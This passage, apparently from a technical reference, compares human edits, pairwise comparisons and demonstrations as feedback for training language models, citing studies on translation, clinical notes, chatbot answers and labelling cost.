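*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that edits are also more reliable than choices. The paper studies machine translation, where one version may be more fluent and another more faithful, and the two may also differ in formality or terminology. A rater choosing between two plausible translations has to weigh all these differences. An editor starts with one translation and tries to improve it, so the edited version is clearly the one the editor prefers. Translation companies already pay people to correct machine output before publication. They typically throw the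 original away, but keeping it would give them a comparison at no extra cost.

This makes the edit a reliable record of what the editor prefers, but not of what is correct. If an editor replaces a correct figure with a wrong one, the resulting pair trains the model toward the error.

### Are choices less reliable than ratings?

Berger and colleagues also cite evidence that pairwise choices between translations are less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. The evidence comes from *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), whose results only partly support the claim. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks one at a time, while 14 others chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. The table shows how much the raters agreed, using a chance-corrected measure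 similar to kappa.

| Raters and items included | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as collected | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for harsh and lenient raters | 0.28 | – |
| Without the least consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Before any adjustment, rating and choosing were equally unreliable. Rating was much more reliable only after the researchers dropped the raters who contradicted themselves most, which left eight people in one group and five in the other. People who judged the same items twice were more consistent when choosing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), though that difference could be due to chance.

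Ratings trained better reward models than choices did. The models' scores correlated with an automatic measure of translation quality at 0.22 after training on ratings and 0.13 after training on choices. But the gap was no smaller when the researchers replaced the human judgments with simulated ones without human error (0.26 against 0.13). Ratings therefore probably did better because they carry more information, not because raters choose badly.

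Other evidence favours choosing between two outputs. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), raters judged how well a reply addressed a person's particular concern about vaccines. They agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two replies and on 44.2% when they scored one. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement, which may explain some of the difference.

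The case for edits is strongest for close pairs, where choices are least stable, and can't rest on a general finding that people are bad at choosing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs with a strong preference, because people often changed their minds about the others. An editor doesn't need two outputs that differ clearly in quality.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

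Berger and colleagues trained a translation model on 7,000 edited sentences from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian. They used the edits as demonstrations, as comparisons, or as both. For the comparisons they used a method that needs no separate reward model. It looks at how much the log-probability of each version has changed since training began, and minimises

loss = (change for the edit − change for the original − 1/(2β))²

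With their β of 0.1, the target is a gap of 5. The loss depends only on the gap, so it is zero whether the edit gains 5 and the original doesn't change, or the edit loses 10 and the original loses 15. In the second case, the model has shifted toward the edit relative to the original but has become less likely to write either.

The table shows scores from an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100.

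| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Human edits of them | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Model before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Trained on edits as demonstrations | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Trained on edits as comparisons | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The Russian results show most clearly why the order matters. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the sentence it was given. Comparisons alone taught it to rank translations but hardly taught it to translate, a problem that demonstrations fixed.

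Training the model on edits as demonstrations also made the originals more likely, mistakes included, because an edit shares most of its words with the original. Later training on comparisons lowered the original's probability. For German, the model gave the edit a higher probability than the original in 58% of test pairs before training, 62% after demonstrations and 70% after both steps.

For German, though, the second step added only half a point, on a measure that ranks the trained model above the professional edits it learned from. All of the texts were single sentences, and no person judged the results. Berger and colleagues collected no ordinary choices between translations, so their experiment shows how to use edits but not whether models learn more from edits than from choices.

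*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also treats an edit as both a demonstration and a comparison. It points out that ordinary comparisons pair two outputs from the model, whereas an edit pairs the model's output with text a person wrote. If the model would rarely have written that text itself, comparisons alone may do little to teach it to, which fits the Russian results.

A developer can also ask for a choice and an edit together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's raters picked the better of two responses, stated how strongly they preferred it, and could then improve it, either directly or by telling the model what to fix. In part of the data, an edited response therefore ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one. This yields three pairs instead of one but doesn't save reading time, because the rater still has to read both candidates.

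### Clinicians correcting consultation notes

Doctors' notes are a better test than single sentences because an editor has to know what happened in the whole consultation. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners work through 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. For each one, the practitioners listened to a recording, took their own notes, and then corrected five written notes. Models had written four of these and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth, but the practitioners didn't know this.

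| Average per note | Doctor's note | Model's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time to edit | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements found | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions found | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length | 16.9 sentences | 21.5 sentences |

Editing was quick. Each clinician spent about 30 hours on the project, or 32 minutes per consultation, and the five edits took only 11 of those minutes. They spent most of the rest listening and listing the errors. As with summaries of books, a project that needs many edits should have each person go through the source once and then edit several candidates.

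The time spent editing a note correlated more strongly with the number of omissions (0.77) than with the number of incorrect statements (0.54), probably because editors have to type out a missing fact but can often just delete a false one.

Clinicians also agreed least about omissions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.54 on the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 on the number of omissions. Two clinicians could report the same number but mean different errors, so the researchers also measured the overlap between the words each had marked, with 1 meaning identical selections. The overlap was 0.43 for incorrect statements and 0.27 for omissions.

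Suppose a note has N errors and each clinician independently notices a share p of them. Each then lists pN errors, and two clinicians have p²N in common, so

overlap = p²N / pN = p

On that assumption, a clinician would notice fewer than half of the incorrect statements and only about a quarter of the omissions. The true shares are probably higher, because two people can mark the same fault using different words, and many of the "omissions" were matters of style, since some clinicians record every detail and others only the most important facts. Moramarco and colleagues had no verified list of errors, so nobody knows how many the clinicians missed.

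A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes. In one, the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children had all been vomiting, although the patient had mentioned only one child, and the five clinicians' corrections were right. The senior clinician found nothing wrong with the other note, but three of the five had marked errors in it. The doctor had reasonably inferred some of the marked statements, such as that the patient didn't check their blood sugar at home. A model trained on those corrections would learn to avoid acceptable statements.

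### The time an edit takes

It is harder to establish how much time editing saves over writing from scratch. Moramarco and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which three clinicians edited generated notes faster than they wrote new ones, though editing may have been more mentally demanding.

A better draft doesn't necessarily save an editor much time either. In *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), eight professional editors corrected the language of 5,789 sentences, both in the original and after each of two grammar tools had made a first pass. The originals took 31.2 seconds each, and the sentences a tool had already corrected took 26.8 or 27.5 seconds, depending on the tool, a saving of about 4 seconds, or 12% to 14%. Paraphrasing added the most time, but deciding whether a sentence needed correction also added a noticeable amount.

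Even after a first pass, these editors needed about 1.6 seconds per word. At that rate, editing a 10,000-word report would take well over four hours, while reading two such reports to compare them would take 80 minutes. The sentences came from tests of grammar correction, so an AI-written report would probably need fewer language changes. But the editors didn't have to check facts, and fact-checking would take up much of the time spent editing a report.

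In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten students, most of them studying translation, correct some machine-translated sentences and only mark the wrong words in others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, a difference of 42 seconds. The students agreed more on how much of a sentence was wrong when they corrected (0.54) than when they marked (0.20), based on the share of words each person changed or marked.

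For the same amount of student effort, markings improved the translation model more than corrections did, even though agreement was higher for corrections. About 1,000 corrected sentences and 1,000 marked ones improved the model by similar amounts. When the researchers used only a fifth of the corrections, to match the effort spent on markings, an automatic measure of the remaining errors fell from 58.6 to 57.4 with markings and to 57.9 with corrections.

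A single score for each sentence, calculated from the same markings or corrections, also worked almost as well as showing the model which words were wrong. This is evidence against one supposed advantage of edits, that they show where the errors are, but only for single sentences. In a report of 500 sentences, a single score would give the model very little information about where the errors were.

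Raters can also leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters marked the passages they liked and disliked and explained why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each step produced a pair of versions that differed in one passage. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices or on complete rewrites. This looks promising for long outputs because raters don't have to rewrite anything and each pair still isolates a fault. However, raters still have to read the whole output to find the faults, and the model's rewrite may not fix them.

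### Separating criticism from editing

NVIDIA had different people write the feedback and make the edits when it built a dataset of edited chatbot answers. According to *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer. NVIDIA kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most on how helpful the answer was and gave them to an editor, who had to revise the answer accordingly. The final set has 14,461 edited answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual questions.

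In this project, a bad edit was one that ignored the feedback and followed the editor's own view of what needed changing. Bad edits were common at first. In the disagreements the researchers sampled, the feedback writers were right far more often than the editors. The researchers suspect the incentives were to blame, since an editor who admits to a serious problem then has to fix it. Bad edits also shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33, possibly because deleting is easier than writing.

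Edits may reduce length bias in ordinary prose. The edited versions of general answers were only 2% longer on average, so a reward model trained on the pairs would be less likely to learn that longer is better. But the change in length varied a lot between individual edits, and coding answers grew by 35%, probably because editors added comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases.

The researchers then trained a model to edit answers in response to feedback, using the human edits as demonstrations. The model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. Ordinary training on demonstrations rewards a model for predicting each token (a word or word fragment) correctly. If an editor changed 20 tokens in a 400-token answer, a model that copied the original would still get about 95% of the tokens right.

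To stop the model from copying answers unchanged, NVIDIA trained a reward model to prefer good edits over bad edits and unchanged answers, and used it for reinforcement learning. The unchanged answers disappeared, but the score on a benchmark of difficult requests rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error.

This kind of copying is a risk for models that see the draft and learn to revise it. A model that learns to answer from the request alone has no draft to copy, but it can still learn any faults the editor left in the text.

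### What editors leave in place

Editors tend to keep the draft's structure and wording, much as reviewers may keep labels that a model has drafted for them. In a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, students edited a machine translation that had turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano", and the edited version kept the mistake. The researchers saw this as part of a pattern in which editors fixed obvious problems but missed errors of meaning that didn't make a sentence read badly. In a long report, an editor could easily correct every awkward phrase and still miss a wrong figure in a smooth paragraph.

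The same students also changed many sentences that were already fine. They left only 3 of about 1,000 sentences unchanged when asked to correct them, but found no errors in 26% when asked to mark errors. Every unnecessary change creates a pair in which neither version is better, which weakens the claim that edits are reliable comparisons. Asking raters to change as little as possible might help, as might adding a "no correction needed" button.

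Omissions are a worse problem because the draft gives an editor no sentence to correct. The clinicians had listened to the consultation and taken notes before they saw any draft, and they still disagreed most about what was missing. An editor who starts from the draft and consults the source only to check the draft's claims will probably miss more. Making notes on what a good answer should contain before reading the draft would reduce this risk but take extra time.

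Edits are least useful when the draft takes the wrong approach. Suppose a code change stores each customer's balance as a number that several parts of a program update separately, when the program should calculate it from a list of payments. To fix this, an editor would have to rewrite most of the change, which takes about as long as starting again. An editor paid per task has an incentive to tidy the code and leave the design as it is. A rater choosing between this change and one with a sound design could reject this one as soon as they noticed the problem.

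NVIDIA excluded answers that most raters had found unhelpful, because it judged that they needed to be completely rewritten. It also skipped requests that called for more than 2,000 words. The edited answers averaged roughly 270 words before editing, so the project offers little evidence about long reports. Excluding the worst drafts saves editors' time, but a model trained only on the remaining edits gets no examples of drafts that bad. A project could let editors reject a draft and give a reason, then pair the rejected draft with a better answer to the same request.

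## When writing or editing is worth more than comparing

A developer who has an expert for a day can ask for comparisons, edits or demonstrations. The best choice depends on how many of each the expert can produce in that time and how much a model learns from each one.

### The time each label takes

The cost model below is this reference's own, and it is deliberately simple. Let S be the time to read the source material, L the length of a candidate in words, v the reading speed, u the writing speed, d the time to decide, P the time to plan an answer, and e the share of words an editor changes. Then

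comparison = S + 2L/v + d

edit = S + L/v + eL/u

demonstration = S + P + L/u

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Someone looking for faults probably reads more slowly.

The writing speed of 20 words a minute is an assumption, and it is fast for difficult material. The book-summary raters took 4 minutes to write at most 96 words about a passage, or at most 24 words a minute. For whole books, they took over an hour to write at most 290 words, or fewer than 5 words a minute.

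The share of words changed varies a lot. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 16 people draft emails from GPT-4, which they could edit or ignore. The final emails differed from the drafts by 43% on average. In the translations that Berger and colleagues used, editors changed about 36% of the words in the German test set and 14% in the Russian training set. The Russian figure is low mainly because editors left 57% of the sentences alone. In the rest, they changed roughly 31% of the words. The unedited sentences provide no comparisons.

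The table applies the model to a 150-word email with no source material and to a 10,000-word report. It allows 30 seconds to decide between two emails and a minute to plan one. For the report, it allows an hour to read the sources, an hour to plan and ten minutes to decide. The last column adds the time to check 200 claims per candidate at 41 seconds each, the pace at which Krishna and colleagues' raters checked clauses. This adds 137 minutes to an edit, which involves checking one candidate, and twice that to a comparison, which involves checking two.

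| Minutes per label | Email | Report, reading only | Report, with claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1.8 | 154 | 427 |
| Edit changing 14% | 1.7 | 172 | 309 |
| Edit changing 43% | 3.9 | 317 | 454 |
| Demonstration | 8.5 | 620 | 620 or more |

If C is the time to check one candidate, an edit is quicker than a comparison when

e < u/v + u(C + d)/L

This gives a limit of 15% for the email, 10% for the report without checking, and 38% for the report with checking. Length alone is hardly a reason to edit rather than compare, because reading and rewriting both take longer as the text grows. Time-consuming checking is a reason, because an editor has only one candidate to check. The limits also depend on writing speed, and all three are half as high for someone who writes 10 words a minute.

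Demonstrations take the longest in every column. Even if a comparison is counted as reading time alone, a person would have to write almost 120 words a minute, nearly half their reading speed, to finish a demonstration as quickly. For the report, a demonstration is as fast as a comparison only if checking one candidate takes nearly four hours, or about 70 seconds per claim. That is possible, since the readers who checked summaries of novels spent over five minutes per claim. But a writer also has to get 200 facts right, and looking them up could take much longer than the hour allowed for planning.

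The experts in *GDPval* took 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, compared with an estimated 404 minutes to do one. If reviewing a single deliverable takes half the grading time, and repair time is proportional to the share of the work redone, editing is faster than comparing only when the expert redoes less than about 13% of the work.

Each comparison takes less time when a rater reads several candidates for the same task. If someone reads and checks three reports and then compares every pair, each comparison takes 209 minutes instead of 427. Editing all three, with 14% of the words changed, takes 269 minutes per edit. But the rater would have to remember three long reports, which could make the comparisons less accurate.

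A rater can also answer several questions about one pair. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compared two videos of a robot on several qualities, some of which they named themselves. This took less time per verdict than asking for one verdict per pair. But the verdicts may overlap, because a rater who likes one video overall may prefer it on every quality.

### How much a verdict can tell a model

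A verdict between two equally likely options carries one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is a guess. If it is right with probability p, it carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Accuracy | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed per bit | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
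| 90% | 0.53 | 2 | 97% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 4 | 90% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8 | 78% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 | 65% |

When a rater's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, each comparison loses about nine tenths of its information. Information grows roughly with the square of the rater's margin over the 50% expected from guessing. A rater who takes twice as long therefore needs a margin about 1.4 times as large to justify the extra time, such as about 64% accuracy instead of 60%.

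The same reasoning shows when checking claims is worth the time. Suppose raters who only read the two reports are right 70% of the time. Checking the claims raises the time from 154 to 427 minutes, so it yields more information per hour only if it raises accuracy above about 82%. Accuracy may well rise that much when the reports differ mainly in their facts, but probably not when one is simply better argued.

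Measured in bits per hour, very quick judgments can look very productive. The lawyers who compared legal documents made about 31 comparisons an hour at their median pace, and their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, which gives up to 2.6 bits an hour. A rater who spends 154 minutes comparing two reports and is right 80% of the time produces about 0.1 bits an hour, though the reports are several times longer than the legal documents.

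Much of the apparent information in the lawyers' verdicts may have been about length, which a program could have measured for free. If the lawyers would have been right only 56% of the time without the influence of length, each verdict carried about 0.01 bits about anything else, an eighth of the apparent amount.

Hasty raters tend to rely on the same surface features, and the reward model learns those features too. If their errors were random, the model would average them out over thousands of comparisons, and hasty comparisons would be worth the raters' time, because even 0.01 bits per verdict adds up to 0.3 bits an hour.

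### Votes and shared mistakes

Asking three raters about the same pair helps less than one might expect. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time and provides about 0.25 bits. If the same raters judged three different pairs, they would provide 0.36 bits in total. Spreading the raters out is usually better for training a reward model, since each has to read two candidates either way. Voting makes more sense when a particular verdict matters, as in a test set. A single rater who is right 80% of the time provides slightly more information than the majority verdict of three who are right 70% of the time.

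Voting can make a shared bias worse. By the earlier estimate, a lawyer chooses the better document about 67% of the time when it is longer and 45% when it is shorter. A majority of three such lawyers would be right 74% of the time when the better document is longer and 43% when it is shorter. With 17 lawyers, the majority would be right only about a third of the time when the better document is shorter.

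*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics experiment in which five volunteers chose between animated clips. The screen showed each clip's score under the true reward to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower score, because movements that score well can look clumsy or indirect. A majority vote would then pick the wrong clip if the developer wants a robot that scores well, but the volunteers may have been right if the developer wants one that people are comfortable watching. The developer has to decide between these goals before treating the majority's choice as correct.

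An editor can also share the bias, for example by adding material to every draft. However, the developer can measure how much length the edits add and ask editors to keep each draft the same length. This is harder with two independently written reports, because they differ in many other ways.

### Why the bits in a demonstration are not comparable

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes why it is puzzling that reinforcement learning works. A model that imitates text gets a training signal from every token. In reinforcement learning, it often gets only one signal, success or failure, for an output that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it should learn very little.

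The numbers for a long report are just as lopsided. If each word of a 10,000-word human-written report carries 3 bits of information under a language model's predictions, the report carries 30,000 bits, as many as about 108,000 comparisons at 80% accuracy. But the report isn't worth that many comparisons, because most of those bits record choices of wording and order that hardly matter.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how demonstrations and rewards differ as training signals. A demonstration has no score to show which of its features made it good, so the model has to learn all of them. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about quality. Over many samples, helpful features correlate with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant ones average out.

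They tested this by allowing only a few of a model's parameters to change, which limits how much it can store. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 76% on school maths problems. With 13 adjustable parameters, reinforcement learning raised its score to 91% and imitation raised it to 83%. With 120 adjustable parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Imitation worked best when at least a million parameters could change, as one would expect if imitation has more to store.

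The gain is less certain than it looks, because another table in the paper lists a starting score of 88.2% for the same model. The rewards also came from a program that compared final answers, so they had none of the noise in human verdicts. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, for a total of 90,000 rewards. People who judge correctly 80% of the time would have to make more than 320,000 comparisons to provide as much information. The experiment supports the explanation of why bits differ, but it doesn't show that comparisons are worth more per hour of human work.

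Training on demonstrations can also need far less data. In *RENEW* (2026), models learning to predict what happens next in small games needed about a million preference labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 examples of the correct next state. Each prediction had only one correct answer, so every part of it mattered. A program supplied the labels, and the models would probably have needed even more from human raters. In one game, choosing more informative pairs roughly halved the final error with the same number of labels.

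A demonstration is most useful when much of its content has to be exactly right. A model can learn a lot from a price quote with 40 correct figures that it would learn slowly from comparisons. When it learns from an essay on the same company, it picks up many choices that another good writer would have made differently.

Theory supports this distinction. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) uses a result by Setlur and colleagues about imitating experts whose solutions vary. With n demonstrations, the shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than

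σ / √n

where σ measures how much the experts' solutions vary. With a learned verifier, a model that scores proposed answers, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To halve the shortfall, a developer would need four times as many demonstrations but only twice as much data for the verifier. These are statements about large datasets that leave out constant factors, so they can't say which is better for the first hundred reports.

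*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that learning a reward model first helps when the rule for judging an output is simpler than the procedure for producing it, because a model can learn a simple rule, such as "the totals must match the table", from less data. The advantage should be smaller for merger memos if judging one takes nearly as much legal knowledge as writing one.

Imitation also has a problem with long sequences of steps, because a model that learns only from experts' runs never sees what to do after a mistake. An early error can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) argues that imitation therefore needs more examples than learning with a verifier. But the verifier in that paper learns from verdicts on partial solutions, which show where a solution went wrong. A rater's choice between two 150-step traces gives far less information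 about where the errors are.

### When the model writes better than the expert

A model trained to imitate demonstrations is limited by the skill of the people who write them. This mattered little when models were much worse than professionals. But GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its *GDPval* comparisons, so the professional's version was better only about 15% of the time. Most demonstrations from those professionals would be no better than the model's own work. Comparisons don't have this limit, because the model writes the candidates and the expert only has to recognise the better one.

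Shaikh and colleagues avoid part of the problem by turning demonstrations into comparisons. They first train a model briefly to imitate a few examples from one person. The model then answers the same requests, and the method ranks the person's version above all of the model's answers. It also ranks answers from later rounds of training above those from earlier rounds. A handful of demonstrations can therefore produce as many comparisons as the developer wants, with no further human work.

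In one study, 16 people each gave four example emails. They preferred this method's emails in 68.8% of comparisons with other methods, versus 55.5% for plain imitation of the same examples and 46.9% for GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt.

Shaikh and colleagues also say that such a model can do better than the person it learned from, and give a condition that guarantees it. The condition is algebraically equivalent to the trained model scoring higher than the person, so it shows that improvement is possible but doesn't help predict when it will happen. The method also assumes that the person's text is better than the model's, which is reasonable for someone's own email style but a poor assumption when the model already matches professionals.

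### Experiments on cost

Few experiments compare the methods at equal cost. The closest is by Raghavendra and colleagues, who found demonstrations better for small budgets and comparisons mostly better for larger ones. They cite sources that give similar prices for the two, $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. They also simulated other prices for school maths and instruction following, from demonstrations costing ten times as much as comparisons to comparisons costing five times as much as demonstrations. At most prices, comparisons were the better use of money after some initial demonstrations. Extra demonstrations were worth buying only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons.

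The cost model gives ratios within that range for several of the long tasks:

| Task | Cost of a demonstration relative to a comparison |
|---|---|
| 10,000-word report, reading only | 4.0 |
| *GDPval* deliverable | 3.7 |
| 10,000-word report, with claims checked | 1.5 or more |
| Summary of a novel, one label per reading | 1.1 |

This suggests that comparisons could still be better value for long outputs once a model has had some demonstrations. However, a price ratio doesn't account for rater accuracy. If raters are right 80% of the time about short answers and 60% about reports, a developer needs almost ten times as many comparisons of reports to get the same information. This raises the effective price of comparisons almost tenfold, which could put the last two tasks in the table outside the range that Raghavendra and colleagues tested.

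The initial demonstrations mattered mainly because the models had not yet learned to answer questions. They often answered maths problems with one word and no steps. Training on 10,000 comparisons didn't teach them the required format, but first using a tenth of the budget for demonstrations did. A current chatbot already writes step-by-step answers, so it may need demonstrations only for formats or methods it doesn't know.

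In Shaikh and colleagues' own comparison, demonstrations had a much larger advantage. One of the researchers wrote four example emails and also made 500 comparisons. The comparisons did not help when the candidates came from the original model, because neither candidate was close to what the researcher wanted. When the candidates came from a model already trained on the four examples, 500 comparisons were still not enough to match the new method.

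The paper gives no times for this test. At the email rates in the cost model, four edits take about 15 minutes and 500 comparisons take nearly 15 hours. The gap would be large even if those rates were badly wrong. But the test covered only one person's style, and the demonstrations benefited from a training method that multiplies them. The test is good evidence only that comparisons are wasteful when neither candidate is near the target.

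Comparing methods by human time instead of number of labels can reverse which one looks better. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared preferences with simpler labels that people could give more quickly. After 20 minutes of human time, the agents trained on preferences performed considerably better, even though people had answered fewer questions. Preferences alone had no obvious effect on the study's safety measure, and only the method that also asked people to justify their choices stood out on it. The study didn't test demonstrations.

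Raters' effort matters as well as their time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered questions about a robot's behaviour rated the physical demand at 3.8, against 31.7 for a separate group who moved the robot's arm to show it what to do. There was no evidence that answering questions was mentally harder. An expert saves no such physical effort by comparing reports instead of writing them, and may find it more tiring to hold two reports in mind than to write one.

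### Using a partial edit

Whether an edit works better as a demonstration or as a comparison depends on how thorough the editor was. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* tested this with a language model as the editor. A thorough editor changed each draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "question answering style". A partial editor satisfied only some of them each time. The table shows how much a thorough editor still had to change after training, relative to the draft's length, so lower is better.

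| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Partial edits were almost useless as demonstrations for summaries, because the model learned to copy the faults the editor had left in. They were more useful as comparisons, since a partly improved text is still better than the original. When the edits were thorough, demonstrations worked better for summaries and comparisons worked better for emails. Using both helped a great deal with summaries but not with emails.

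The models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim their outputs. This may explain why one result was worse than no training. The drafts were also short, and the editor was simulated, so it never got tired or missed an item by accident. Still, people who edit a 10,000-word report will usually leave some faults in it, so a developer should be wary of treating their edits only as text to imitate.

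### Which conditions favour which method

When several labels require the same reading, it makes sense to collect them from one person rather than stop after one comparison. After 12 hours with a novel, for example, a reader can write a summary in about another hour. When tests are easy to run, comparisons gain an advantage over edits, because a second candidate takes less effort to check. Such tests can also replace many human verdicts, as with the 90,000 automatic maths rewards.

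Local faults favour edits, while faults of structure favour comparisons, since an editor would have to rewrite most of the text.

Raters who can't do a task themselves can't write demonstrations or repair difficult faults. They can only compare answers, which helps only if they can still recognise a good one. The raters who had three minutes to check answers about long passages often approved whichever argument sounded convincing. Giving such raters more time, or a test they can run, is better than collecting more of their votes.

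The table classifies the earlier cases by these conditions. The last column is a judgment based on the cost model and the evidence for each case, not an experimental result.

| Task | One reading serves several labels | Cheap tests | Faults mostly local | Rater could do the task | Likely best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a passage | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Comparisons, after some demonstrations |
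| Summary of a novel | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Several comparisons and one demonstration per reader |
| Consultation note | Yes | No | Mostly, except omissions | Yes | Edits |
| Legal memo | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Edits, or comparisons that control for length |
| Research report | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, slowly | Edits if the structure is sound |
| Large code change | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Tests, then comparisons; edits for small bugs |
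| Agent trace | Partly | For the result | No | Sometimes | Check the result, then compare the steps if it is a tie |
| Professional deliverable | Yes | Seldom | Partly | Yes | Comparisons, or edits for small repairs |

The choice between these methods depends on how good the model is. When the model is weak, experts need to write demonstrations because neither of its candidates is worth choosing. As it improves, comparisons become more useful, and edits take less work because less of each draft needs changing. Even when the model's drafts are better than what the expert would write, the expert may still be able to spot and fix a single error.

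A developer can let an expert read and check one report before deciding whether to edit it or compare it with another. Reading, checking and comparing a second report would take another 189 minutes at the rates above, so editing is quicker if the expert expects to repair the first in less than about three hours. If the whole approach is wrong, the expert can reject the report and ask for another candidate.
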